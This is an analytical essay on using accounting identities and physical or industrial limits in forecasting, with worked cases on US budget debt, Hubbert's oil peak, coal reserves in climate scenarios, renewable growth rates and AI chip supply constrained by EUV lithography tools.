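A forecaster who fills in these tables can't assume a rise in spending without saying who lends the money and who owes it afterwards. The model also carries the debt into the next year, when the private sector must pay interest on 104 instead of 100. Because all rows and columns sum to zero, the last equation follows from the others and can be used to check the arithmetic.

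Bezemer's *No One Saw This Coming* (2009) contrasts this with the Washington University Macro Model, a forecasting model that US policymakers used. It had about 600 variables, but its only financial ones were the money supply and interest rates, and these depended entirely on the rest of the economy. It left out credit and debt, so it couldn't produce a recession caused by too much debt. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that ran it put the chance of a recession below 50%.

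The accounting identities don't predict behaviour, though. Godley took interest rates, exchange rates, asset prices and the flow of new lending as inputs from outside the model. In one test, he estimated an equation for private spending on data up to mid-1997 and used it to predict the following five quarters. Its largest error was 0.6%, but the equation used the actual figures for income, borrowing and share prices in those quarters. The test shows that spending follows income and credit, but the equation can't predict when credit will dry up. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Schlefer quotes, called Godley's later models a "gallant failure" because they were still insufficient in a crisis.

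### The debt-ratio identity

In the example, private debt rises from 100 to 104, but this doesn't necessarily make it harder to carry. If GDP grew by 4.5% in money terms to reach 100, the ratio of debt to GDP fell slightly, from 104.5% of the previous year's GDP to 104% of this year's.

Finance ministries and budget offices use the same relation for government debt:

b = b₋₁ × (1 + i) / (1 + g) − p

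Here b is debt as a share of GDP at the end of the year, and b₋₁ is the share a year earlier. The average interest rate on the debt is i, the growth rate of GDP in money terms is g, and p is the primary balance, the budget surplus before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Some versions add a term for changes in debt outside the budget, such as government borrowing to rescue a bank.

Only b₋₁ is known in advance. CBO's 1999 outlook projected that federal debt would fall from $3,720 billion (44.3% of GDP) at the end of 1998 to $865 billion (6.4%) at the end of 2009. These figures imply that nominal GDP would grow by about 4.4% a year, to $13.5 trillion. If the debt had stayed at $3,720 billion, that growth would have cut the ratio to 27.5%. The other 21 percentage points of the decline depended on surpluses that CBO projected by assuming Congress would keep to its spending caps until 2002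 and pass no new tax cuts.

The required primary balance is sensitive to these assumptions. To hold debt at 44.3% of GDP with 4.4% growth and a 5.4% interest rate (CBO's projection for ten-year Treasury notes), the government needs a primary surplus of about 0.4% of GDP. If growth is one percentage point lower, the required surplus doubles.

By the end of 2009 the debt was just over half of GDP. CBO's January 2001 projection had gone wrong in the same way. It showed surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits of about $6.2 trillion, according to CBO estimates quoted by TaxProf Blog. CBO says that its baselines are "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes", because they assume that current law won't change. That is a fair defence for the part of the error that came from new laws. But in 1992 CBO had projected a deficit of $322 billion for 2000, and the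 result was a surplus of $236 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Uncertainty in Budget Projections* attributes almost all of that error to assumptions about the economy and its effect on the budget. The identity held in all these years, whichever assumption was wrong.

### What an identity leaves open

The sectoral balances can't show what causes what. Godley thought that tight budgets and weak exports had left private borrowing as the only source of growth. The same figures are consistent with the opposite story, in which households borrowed and spent freely and their spending raised tax receipts, which moved the budget into surplus. CBO's outlook gives this story some support, since federal revenue grew by 8.1% a year from 1994 to 1998 and spending by only 3.1%. President Clinton's economic advisers read the external deficit differently, arguing that the matching inflow of foreign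 capital could be good if it paid for productive investment.

Godley answered with evidence from outside the identity. Business investment had risen only from 9% to 11% of GDP since 1992, and firms had paid for almost all of it from their own profits. Households accounted for the entire private deficit. American companies also invested more abroad than foreign companies invested in the United States. These facts are good evidence against the view that foreigners were paying for an investment boom. They are weaker evidence against the view that household borrowing produced the budget surplus, though Godley's model partly allows for this effect, since the surplus disappears in the projections where borrowing falls.

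It is also easy to claim more than an identity supports. The blogger Steve Roth, in Asymptosis' *How Accounting "Constrains" Economics*, explains that accounting can show that economic reasoning is wrong but not that it is right. He then argues that people can't save more while the government reduces its debt and the trade balance stays the same. The writer Steve Waldman replied in the comments that they can. The identity fixes only the difference between private saving and private investment (S − I), so households can save more by buying newly issued shares in companies that invest the money. In the example economy, private saving could be 10 with private investment of 14, or 20 with private investment of 24.

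An identity gives no date either. Zezza told Schlefer that if everyone had stayed optimistic in 2007, the borrowing could have continued for another one to three years. Godley therefore claimed only that the process would end within a period of years. Such a claim is harder to refute than a dated forecast and less useful to anyone who has to act in a particular year.

The most important objection for forecasting is that any of the terms in the identity can adjust, as the government balance did in 2001. The economists Dean Baker and Nouriel Roubini expected a recession in 2007 because house building was falling, but a weak dollar and growth abroad raised exports enough to delay it until the end of the year. Barkley Rosser describes this case in EconoSpeak's *Did Heterodox Economists Do Better At "Calling It" Than Mainstream Ones?* (2009) and says he doesn't know how exact the timing must be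 before a forecaster deserves credit.

### Do these models forecast better?

Bezemer offers the best-known evidence that they do. He searched for people who had publicly predicted that falling house prices would lead to a recession. He counted only those who had made the prediction themselves, explained their reasoning, linked housing to the wider economy and given some indication of timing. He found twelve, including Godley, Baker, Roubini and Robert Shiller. Bezemer argues that lucky guessers would have had little theory in common, whereas these twelve all paid attention to debt, credit and the link between finance and the rest of the economy. Official forecasters had missed the danger. Three months before the financial crisis began in August 2007, the OECD described its central forecast as "quite benign".

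This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bezemer started from people who had been right, so he couldn't count those who used the same ideas and raised false alarms or saw nothing wrong. By his own account, only three of the twelve, Godley, Steve Keen and Michael Hudson, presented explicit accounting models. Two others belonged to the Austrian school, which emphasizes saving and production. In a comment on his own post, Rosser mentions forecasters who years earlier had predicted disasters that never came, and who later claimed to have foreseen the crash.

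Some of the quotations in Bezemer's table are also unreliable. Information Transfer Economics found that Godley's 2006 "prediction" was assembled from several passages describing what would happen if debt levelled off. Keen's warning that a recession might already have begun was about Australia, which avoided one. Paul Krugman had warned about the housing bubble in 2005, apparently without a model of this kind.

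The economist Noah Smith dismissed Godley's 1999 paper as "basically just chartblogging", adding that anyone who predicts a crash every year or two will eventually be right. Nikiforos replies that Godley's simulations came from a full model and that Godley had described the build-up of private debt that led to the crisis. Godley's paper confirms this, and describing that process in advance takes more than repeatedly predicting a crash. But a fair test would compare all the forecasts from both kinds of model over several decades, including the quiet years, and Bezemer's review covers only one crisis. The record supports the narrower claim that Godley and his colleagues identified the debt that the official projections required, first in 1999 and again in April 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began. They were much less successful at predicting how far output would fall.

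### Naming the term that adjusts

To get a prediction from an identity, a forecaster should name the term that must adjust and say why the others will not. Godley named private borrowing. He expected the external deficit to persist because foreign manufacturers were gaining ground in American markets and the dollar showed no tendency to fall. He expected fiscal policy to stay tight for political reasons. Anyone reading the paper in 2001 could see that the tax cuts had made this last assumption false, and could revise the forecast without redoing the model. Baker and Roubini needed a similar reason why exports wouldn't rise.

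The same rule applies to OpenAI and Anthropic's growing share of the world's computing power. An analyst who predicts that the two companies will have to slow down must explain why chip makers won't be able to expand faster, because the identity doesn't establish that.

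## How firm limits proved in energy forecasting

Energy forecasters have long had to give explanations like this, because anyone who predicts that oil or coal will run short has to say why producers can't expand. Many of these predictions are old enough to check. In 1874 a Pennsylvania geologist predicted that the United States would run out of oil by 1878, as the physicist Alfred Cavallo recounts in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). New fields in Indiana soon proved the prediction wrong. Later forecasters had better data, and some of the limits they proposed held for decades.

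### Hubbert's curve

The best-known of these forecasts came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's research company. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) began by noting that American oil production had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930. Production reached 100 million barrels in 1903, and ten more doublings would have raised it to about 100 billion barrels a year. No finite deposit could support such growth for long, so Hubbert asked when it would stop.

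Hubbert began with an accounting identity. Production starts at zero and returns to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under the curve of yearly production equals all the oil ever produced. The identity doesn't give that total, so Hubbert estimated it at 150 billion barrels, with 130 billion on land and 20 billion offshore. Producers had extracted 52.5 billion by the start of 1956, which left 97.5 billion. They were extracting 2.4 billion a year, and the rate was still rising. The remaining oil also had to cover a long decline, because ageing fields release their oil more and more slowly. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions without a peak around 1965. He then tried a total of 200 billion barrels, which delayed the peak only to about 1970.

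Hubbert drew these curves by hand. In 1962 he fitted an equation, the logistic curve:

Q = Q_max / (1 + a e^(−kt))

Q is all the oil produced up to time t, Q_max is the total that producers will ever extract, and a and k are constants fitted to past data. Yearly production is the slope of this curve. It peaks when half the total is gone, at t = ln(a) / k, and its value then is Q_max × k / 4. Hubbert's fit had a total of 170 billion barrels, a = 46.8 and k = 0.0687, counting from the middle of 1910. The peak comes 56 years later, in 1966, at 2.9 billion barrels a year. (Cavallo's article prints the last constant as 0.687, which would put the peak in 1916, so the figure must have lost a zero.)

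American production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, five years later than Hubbert's main estimate and in line with his higher one. It partly recovered in the 1980s, then fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Many people took the peak as proof of the method. Deming (2023) notes in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that the US National Academy of Sciences called it a "mathematical proof".

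Cavallo fitted the logistic curve to the same data with totals ranging from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The goodness of fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.9946 and 0.9991. The 150-billion-barrel total fitted best, but it put the peak in 1964, when producers were deliberately holding back enough capacity to raise output by half. Hubbert therefore couldn't determine from past production how much oil was left, and he needed independent estimates of the total. Fourteen such estimates from 1956 to 1961 ranged from 145 billion to 600 billion barrels, and half of them were below 200 billion.

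The date of the peak was easier to get right than the total because demand was growing so fast, by 4.7% a year in the 1950s. Cavallo calculates that even a total of 350 billion barrels, twice Hubbert's figure, would have delayed the peak only to 1982. The faster a quantity grows towards a ceiling, the less an error in the ceiling changes when it gets there. If AI computing power triples every year, doubling the ceiling delays that date by less than eight months.

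### Why the total moved

Hubbert's total turned out to be far too low. By 2021 the United States had already produced 239 billion barrels of oil in all, more than his higher total. After 2008, producers began to extract large amounts of oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling horizontally and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid. Yearly output passed the 1970 record in 2018. It averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or 5.0 billion barrels over the year, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In the October edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the EIA expects 13.9 million barrels a day in 2026 and 14.3 million in 2027.

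Hubbert's estimate of 150 billion barrels included only the oil that producers could extract with the methods of the time, which he said recovered about a third of the oil in the ground. His figures therefore imply about 450 billion barrels underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline in production after the peak, but not to start a new rise.

Yet his own paper described such a rise in Illinois. Production there declined for about 25 years after an early boom, then reached a second and much higher peak in 1940, after prospectors began using the seismograph to find oil. Hubbert was right about the direction of American output for about fifty years, so Deming goes too far in arguing that the Illinois case made any forecast from a single curve almost worthless. But Hubbert's method could not predict when a new technique would arrive.

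The EIA now treats the total as a quantity that changes. It estimates "technically recoverable" oil, which includes oil that producers could extract with current or foreseeable technology, whether or not it would pay. For shale and similar rock, it multiplies three numbers:

area with potential × wells per square mile × oil recovered per well

Better drilling raises the third number. Producers can also raise the second by placing wells closer together, although neighbouring wells then take some of each other's oil. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the estimate for the start of 2024 as 310 billion barrels. Adding the 239 billion already produced by 2021 gives about 550 billion, more than three times Hubbert's main figure. Production between 2024 and 2050 can exceed even the 310 billion, because the EIA's model raises the estimate as technology improves.

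The economist M. A. Adelman, in Regulation's *Real Oil Problem* (2004), compared reserves to a warehouse inventory that companies restock by investing. Countries outside the OPEC cartel had about 200 billion barrels of reserves at the end of 1970. Over the next 33 years they produced 460 billion and still had 209 billion left. The stock equation gives the additions:

209 − 200 + 460 = 469 billion barrels

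At the average rate of production in those years, the opening stock alone would have lasted only until the mid-1980s.

Reserves can also lose their value while still in the ground. Adelman points out that Europe's coal output peaked in 1913 and had nearly vanished by 2004, although billions of tons of coal remained. Mining it would have cost more than anyone was willing to pay.

### Coal in a high-emission climate scenario

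Estimates of recoverable oil mostly rose over time, but estimates of recoverable coal fell. Hubbert noted in 1956 that the world coal estimate had dropped from about 6,000 billion tonnes to 2,500 billion, mainly because geologists had begun to count only the coal that miners could extract. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia used a later fall in coal estimates to challenge the climate scenario RCP8.5.

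RCP8.5 was the highest of four paths that climate scientists used for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers often called the path "business as usual". It requires a huge expansion of coal burning by the end of the century.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, traced this expansion to old reserve figures. In the 1990s, the world seemed to have enough coal for 300 years or more at the rate of production at the time, and modellers assumed that coal would always be this plentiful. But those estimates counted all the coal geologists had identified, whether or not miners could extract it, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017). Estimates of the coal that miners could recover at a reasonable cost had since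 fallen by two-thirds, according to Resilience's *Coal Is a Dinosaur and so is the Growth Economy* (2017). Yearly consumption of hard coal had also doubled since 1990.

The number of years that reserves would last at today's rate is a poor guide when consumption is growing. If coal use grows by 2% a year, it is five times as large after 81 years, and over that time the world burns 199 times the amount it burned in the first year. Reserves equal to 300 years of use at the first year's rate would cover that. But if production has doubled since the 300-year figure was calculated and the reserves are unchanged, they equal only 150 years of current use, and with 2% growth the coal runs out after 70 years.

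The scenarios that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) examined commonly had the world burning many times the coal in current reserve estimates by 2100, and they concluded that nobody should use such a path as business as usual. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* argued against RCP8.5 in particular. In a passage quoted by Pielke (2017) in *The politics of unlikely climate scenarios*, they wrote that RCP8.5 no longer offered "physically relevant information" that would justify its prominence in research. The choice of baseline has practical effects, because high-emission baselines had influenced official estimates of the damage done by each ton of carbon dioxide.

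Estimates of recoverable coal fell even though coal prices had doubled since 1990, which weakens the objection that coal reserves could grow as oil reserves did once higher prices made more deposits worth mining. Oil reserves outside OPEC more than tripled if past production is included, but even a rise of that size would not be enough for a scenario that needs many times the available coal.

In another reply in 2020, a group led by the climate scientist Christopher Schwalm found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of RCP8.5. They defended the scenario as a guide to risks up to the middle of the century. Fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about 2100, because very different long-term paths can fit the same early data, as Cavallo found with oil totals. But the coal argument matters mostly for the second half of the century, so both sides could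 be right about the period they focused on.

The coal limit also applies only to emissions from fuel. If warming caused soils and forests to release more carbon than models assume, carbon dioxide could reach high concentrations with much less coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi therefore have a strong case against treating RCP8.5 as an expected future, but a weaker one against using it to study extreme outcomes.

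### Limits on speed

A scenario can stay within every limit on resources and still require people to build power plants faster than they ever have. Aleh Cherp and four colleagues checked climate scenarios for this problem in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021). They assumed that wind and solar power in each country follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. They measured growth as the yearly increase in output divided by the country's total electricity supply. If the S-curve is logistic, its fastest growth is the final level times k / 4, the same formula as Hubbert's peak.

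The early part of an S-curve doesn't reveal where it will end, so Cherp and colleagues looked at countries where growth had already stabilised. At its fastest, onshore wind in these countries typically grew by 0.8% of electricity supply a year, and the middle half of countries lay between 0.6% and 1.1%. For solar the typical figure was 0.6%, with a range of 0.4% to 0.9%. But in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, wind grows by more than 1.3% of the world's electricity supply a year, and solar by more than 1.4%. Wind and solar would have to grow about twice as fast worldwide as they did in a typical country at its fastest, even though countries don't all peak at the same time. Cherp suggested in Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that there may be "natural limits" to how fast wind and solar can expand.

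Choosing countries where growth had stabilised avoids guessing how much faster growth will get in countries where it is still accelerating, but it also excludes those countries, which might set the next record.

*A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin et al., 2021) applies the same idea more broadly. It uses 24 indicators, including the growth of wind, solar and nuclear power, carbon prices, GDP losses and the number of coal plants that would have to close early. Each indicator has thresholds taken from published research and historical data. According to IIASA, an Austrian research institute, concern about feasibility is low if the literature documents a similar change, medium if researchers could plausibly extrapolate to it from what they know, and high if the change is unprecedented and speculative. Brutschin and colleagues found that much of the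 concern came from the limited capacity of governments and other institutions, which scenarios often leave out. Users can change the thresholds, which is sensible because they are judgements about what people can do.

The IAMC, a consortium of climate modellers, has since published *Feasibility concern*, whose criteria vary with the time horizon. For the near term, technologies that take long to build, such as nuclear and hydropower, should not exceed the projects companies have already announced, and solar and wind should stay close to market forecasts. The test of growth rates begins only in 2035. The modellers add that breaking these thresholds is "not strictly impossible".

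Market forecasts for solar have a poor record, however. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's outlook that year projected 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity actually grew about 40% a year. Later outlooks started from the new, higher capacity but kept yearly installations almost flat, while actual installations continued to rise. The agency describes its outlooks as scenarios that follow from given policies, much as CBO describes its budget baselines. That is a better defense of a single miss than of repeated misses in the same direction. A modeller who had used the 2009 outlook as an upper limit would have flagged the actual growth as too fast.

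The benchmark from Cherp and colleagues also soon failed for solar. According to Ember, the world's solar output rose by 474 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of all electricity. That is more than twice the typical national maximum and above the 1.4% median of the 1.5 °C scenarios. Wind output rose by 182 terawatt-hours, or 0.6%, which is within the benchmark.

The two technologies probably differ because factories make solar panels in huge numbers, panels become cheaper as output grows, and owners can install them almost anywhere. A wind farm needs a windy site, a permit and often a new power line. Historical growth rates were a reasonable guide to future growth where the same obstacles remained, but not where falling costs removed them.

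### What a limit depends on

An analyst can judge a limit by asking what would have to change for it to fail, and how long that change would take.

| Limit | What it rests on | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US oil peaks by 1970, from a total of 150 to 200 billion barrels | Extraction methods of 1956 | Right about the date, but output passed the total after shale drilling spread |
| Too little coal for RCP8.5 | The cost of mining, compared with other energy | Not yet tested, since the shortfall comes late in the century |
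| Solar grows by at most 0.4% to 0.9% of supply a year | Growth in countries that adopted it early | Failed within three years |
| Onshore wind grows by at most 0.6% to 1.1% of supply a year | The same | Held in 2024 |

Producers can never extract more oil than the ground holds, but any figure for that limit is an estimate. Hubbert's figures imply that the United States had 450 billion barrels underground in total. Americans have extracted or could extract 550 billion, which exceeds his total because he hadn't counted the oil in dense rock. A ceiling derived from a physical law can likewise be wrong if it relies on a bad measurement.

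In December 2025, EIA (2025) expected American oil output to fall slightly in 2026, to 13.5 million barrels a day. Then conflict in the Middle East cut exports, and the American oil price rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026. Many wells in the largest producing region need $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, so companies drilled more. By October the agency had raised its forecast by 3%, to 13.9 million, though some of the increase came from four offshore projects that had opened in 2025, before the price rose. A price rise of nearly 30% therefore raised output by 3% at most within a year. Over decades, high prices can raise output much more, because they also pay for the search for new methods.

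Hubbert's limit on oil production depended on which extraction methods he assumed, and estimates of how efficient silicon chips can become also depend on assumed methods. The analyst should list the methods that a ceiling assumes and look for alternatives that already work on a small scale. Hubbert had already seen in Illinois that a new method could revive a declining field.

The fastest growth rate on record shows what people have achieved under particular costs and policies. It is a limit only if something prevents faster growth, such as a shortage of sites or trained workers. Extrapolating past growth without explaining what sets the rate can also produce forecasts that are too high, as Mills's forecast of the internet's electricity use was.

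Output over the next year or two depends mostly on equipment that exists or is under construction, so a limit based on that equipment is fairly firm. Over ten years, investors can respond to high prices by building more, and over several decades a new technique can make the limit irrelevant. An analyst should therefore give each limit a date after which it no longer applies. For a limit based on factories or power plants, a natural choice is the date when new ones could be finished if construction started today.

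## Testing a scenario against chip supply

A chip factory that a company starts building today will begin production between 2028 and 2031, so an analyst can estimate the supply of AI chips until then by counting the machines that chip makers own or have ordered. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions about how many of those machines will be used for AI chips and how much each will produce.

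### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip combines processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which come from separate production lines.

The processor begins as a blank silicon wafer. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a mask (a kind of stencil), and then etch material away or deposit more, repeating this layer by layer. On a wafer of the 3-nanometre (3 nm) generation, about 70 layers need such an exposure, about 20 of them in an EUV tool. A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV tool. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers.

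SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stack the dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and the memory.

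A shortage of any one part holds up the finished chip, so output cannot exceed the smallest of three numbers:

chips ≤ min(processor dies / dies per chip, HBM stacks / stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

Epoch AI estimates that factories finish the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. Chips that ship in 2030 therefore depend on wafers processed between late 2029 and the summer of 2030.

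### From wafers to gigawatts

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated a ceiling on AI chip production in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He based it on the number of EUV tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and used Nvidia's Rubin, the generation of AI chips that began shipping in 2026.

1. Filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at the older 5 nm generation, and 170,000 memory wafers.
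2. The 3 nm wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel puts the total at roughly 2 million once the other wafers are included. That leaves 0.9 million passes for 176,000 wafers, or about five each.
3. An EUV tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it makes about 590,000 passes.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
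5. Chip makers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, which brings the total to about 700.
6. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts.

The 700 tools are a stock and the 200 gigawatts are a yearly flow, because the same 3.5 tools can make another gigawatt of chips the following year. The 200 gigawatts are therefore a ceiling on the chips made in 2030, and the total in use by then would be larger.

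Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week by 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, or 26% of the ceiling. Adding that much would take about 180 tools, fewer than chip makers already own. Patel finds the share reasonable because he expected OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation before Rubin) deployed in 2026.

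OpenAI's plan passes on its own, but other companies want the same chips. Elon Musk has spoken of launching 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks that Anthropic and Google each probably need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four plans come to 256 gigawatts a year, which exceeds the ceiling even without counting chips for phones and laptops. A scenario in which one of these companies reaches its goal can be consistent with chip supply when tested alone, but they cannot all reach their goals unless the true ceiling is more than a quarter higher than estimated.

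### ASML's output

When Patel made his estimate, he thought ASML would build only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Each tool's light source comes from San Diego, one of its moving stages from Connecticut, and the other stage and the optics from Europe. Each tool also needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss make them.

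Patel said suppliers were holding back because they doubted the demand. They had lived through several booms and busts, and few of them believed that anyone would buy 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Money was not the obstacle, since the 3.5 tools behind one gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the finished data centre. Part of the limit is therefore the suppliers' willingness to expand, which can change faster than a factory can grow.

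It did change during 2026. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders in April that the company would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". ASML could respond quickly because it had prepared extra manufacturing capability for the next upturn after being able to meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom.

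ASML (2026) said in its July results that it could make around 65 low-NA EUV tools, the standard type, in 2026. It planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into adding another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring output to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would pass Patel's figure for 2030 in 2028. Management expected to expand within its existing buildings, without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*.

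By October, Fouquet was saying that even the planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). So Patel underestimated ASML's output but was right that lithography would run short, and the shortage may come a year earlier than the 2028 or 2029 he expected.

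Yet ASML's new plans raise Patel's ceiling for 2030 only modestly. If ASML increased output by 30% every year through 2030, which is more than it has promised, it would ship about 186 tools in 2030, nearly twice Patel's figure. But the total stock would be about 860 tools instead of 700, and the ceiling would be about 250 gigawatts, because most of the tools working in 2030 will have shipped years earlier. A large error in forecasting yearly shipments can therefore cause a much smaller error in the total stock.

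Patel's tool count also has a timing error in the other direction. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer's factory and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. A tool that leaves ASML in 2030 can therefore contribute little to chips that ship that year. Leaving out the 2030 deliveries cuts the stock on Patel's schedule to about 600 tools and the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

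### Output per tool and per wafer

Patel said he was ignoring improvements in the tools, which have been large. An EUV tool is projected to cost $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million, and by Patel's account its capabilities, including speed, have more than doubled. ASML's suppliers are also raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Owners can upgrade some existing machines, and strong demand for these upgrades helped push ASML's service and upgrade revenue to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Making 700 tools 10% faster has the same effect as adding 70 tools, which is more than ASML plans to produce in all of 2026. Throughput therefore affects the 2030 ceiling more than ASML's delivery schedule does.

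The number of wafers per gigawatt may be the weakest input, and data for 2025 allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers available for that year's chips, or about 400,000. It separately estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networking and cooling. The chips that existed at the start of the year were equivalent to about 7 million Nvidia H100s, which would need about 12 gigawatts at 1,700 watts each with overheads. That leaves about 18 gigawatts for the chips added in 2025. Chip makers therefore used about 22,000 advanced wafers per gigawatt that year, compared with the 61,000 that Patel gives for Rubin.

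The two figures don't cover quite the same things, because Epoch AI counts only the AI chips, while a Rubin system also contains central processors and networking chips, most of them made at 3 nm. The 12 gigawatts for older chips is also approximate. Still, these factors probably don't explain a nearly threefold gap. If Rubin needs half as many 3 nm wafers as Patel says, a gigawatt takes about 1.45 million passes, and the ceiling rises to about 275 gigawatts.

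| Change to Patel's estimate | EUV tools in 2030 | Tools per gigawatt | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 3.5 | 200 |
| Leave out tools shipped during 2030 | 600 | 3.5 | 170 |
| ASML's output grows 30% every year to 2030 | 860 | 3.5 | 250 |
| Every tool is 25% faster | 700 | 2.8 | 250 |
| Rubin needs half as many 3 nm wafers | 700 | 2.5 | 275 |
| AI gets half of the tools | 350 | 3.5 | 100 |

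The table also leaves out chips that factories can make without EUV tools. Patel's interviewer suggested returning to the 7 nm generation, which Chinese factories produce with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. ASML also makes DUV machines, about 130 of the relevant type in 2026, and plans the same 30% increase for 2027. The interviewer reasoned that if a 7 nm wafer carried half as much computing power as a new one, using the old factories might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

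Patel replied that the loss would be much greater than half. Large models run across many chips at once, and older designs spend more of their time moving data between chips. Even Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell generations, which are made with closely related manufacturing processes, differ about twentyfold in speed on some models, although counting arithmetic operations alone suggests a difference of two or three times. He accepted that buyers might turn to 7 nm if they became desperate enough. Such chips would add many gigawatts but much less useful computation, so the 200 gigawatts should be read as a ceiling on chips of the newest generations.

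### Taking capacity from other uses

The last row of the table depends on how much of the world's chip-making capacity buyers of AI chips can take from makers of phones, computers and other products. This reallocation can raise the supply of AI chips long before a new factory opens, but its limit depends on the share AI already has. If AI uses 12% of a resource, its use can grow about eightfold before it reaches the whole supply, compared with only a ninth if it uses 90%.

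In 2025, both situations applied to different inputs of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Companies don't publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides revenue by assumed prices and relies on trade reports for packaging capacity. Errors in those inputs are unlikely to account for a gap between 12% and 90%.

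Packaging and memory were therefore the binding constraints. Nobody else was using much of either, so AI companies couldn't get more by outbidding other buyers and had to wait for suppliers to expand. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By then the four designers' share had fallen to 80–85%. A forecaster who had treated the late-2024 shortage as a limit for 2026 would have been far too pessimistic.

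Memory then became the tighter limit. Chinese companies had been large buyers of HBM, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed that market. American designers took over the supply and used nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and SK Hynix and Micron have said it could last until 2028 or even 2030. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Memory makers compete with processor makers for these machines, and memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation. ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, three times as fast as its sales for advanced processors.

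Patel and Epoch AI disagree about how many more processor wafers can be reallocated to AI. Epoch AI calls wafers a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025, because AI companies could outbid other customers. Patel thinks no more can be taken from phones and computers, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. They disagree partly because they are counting different wafers. Epoch AI's 12% is AI's share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. Rubin needs 3 nm wafers, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70% of those by 2027, partly because Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm. Either way, the capacity left to reallocate is shrinking. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while the total stayed the same, its share would go from 12% to 96% in three years.

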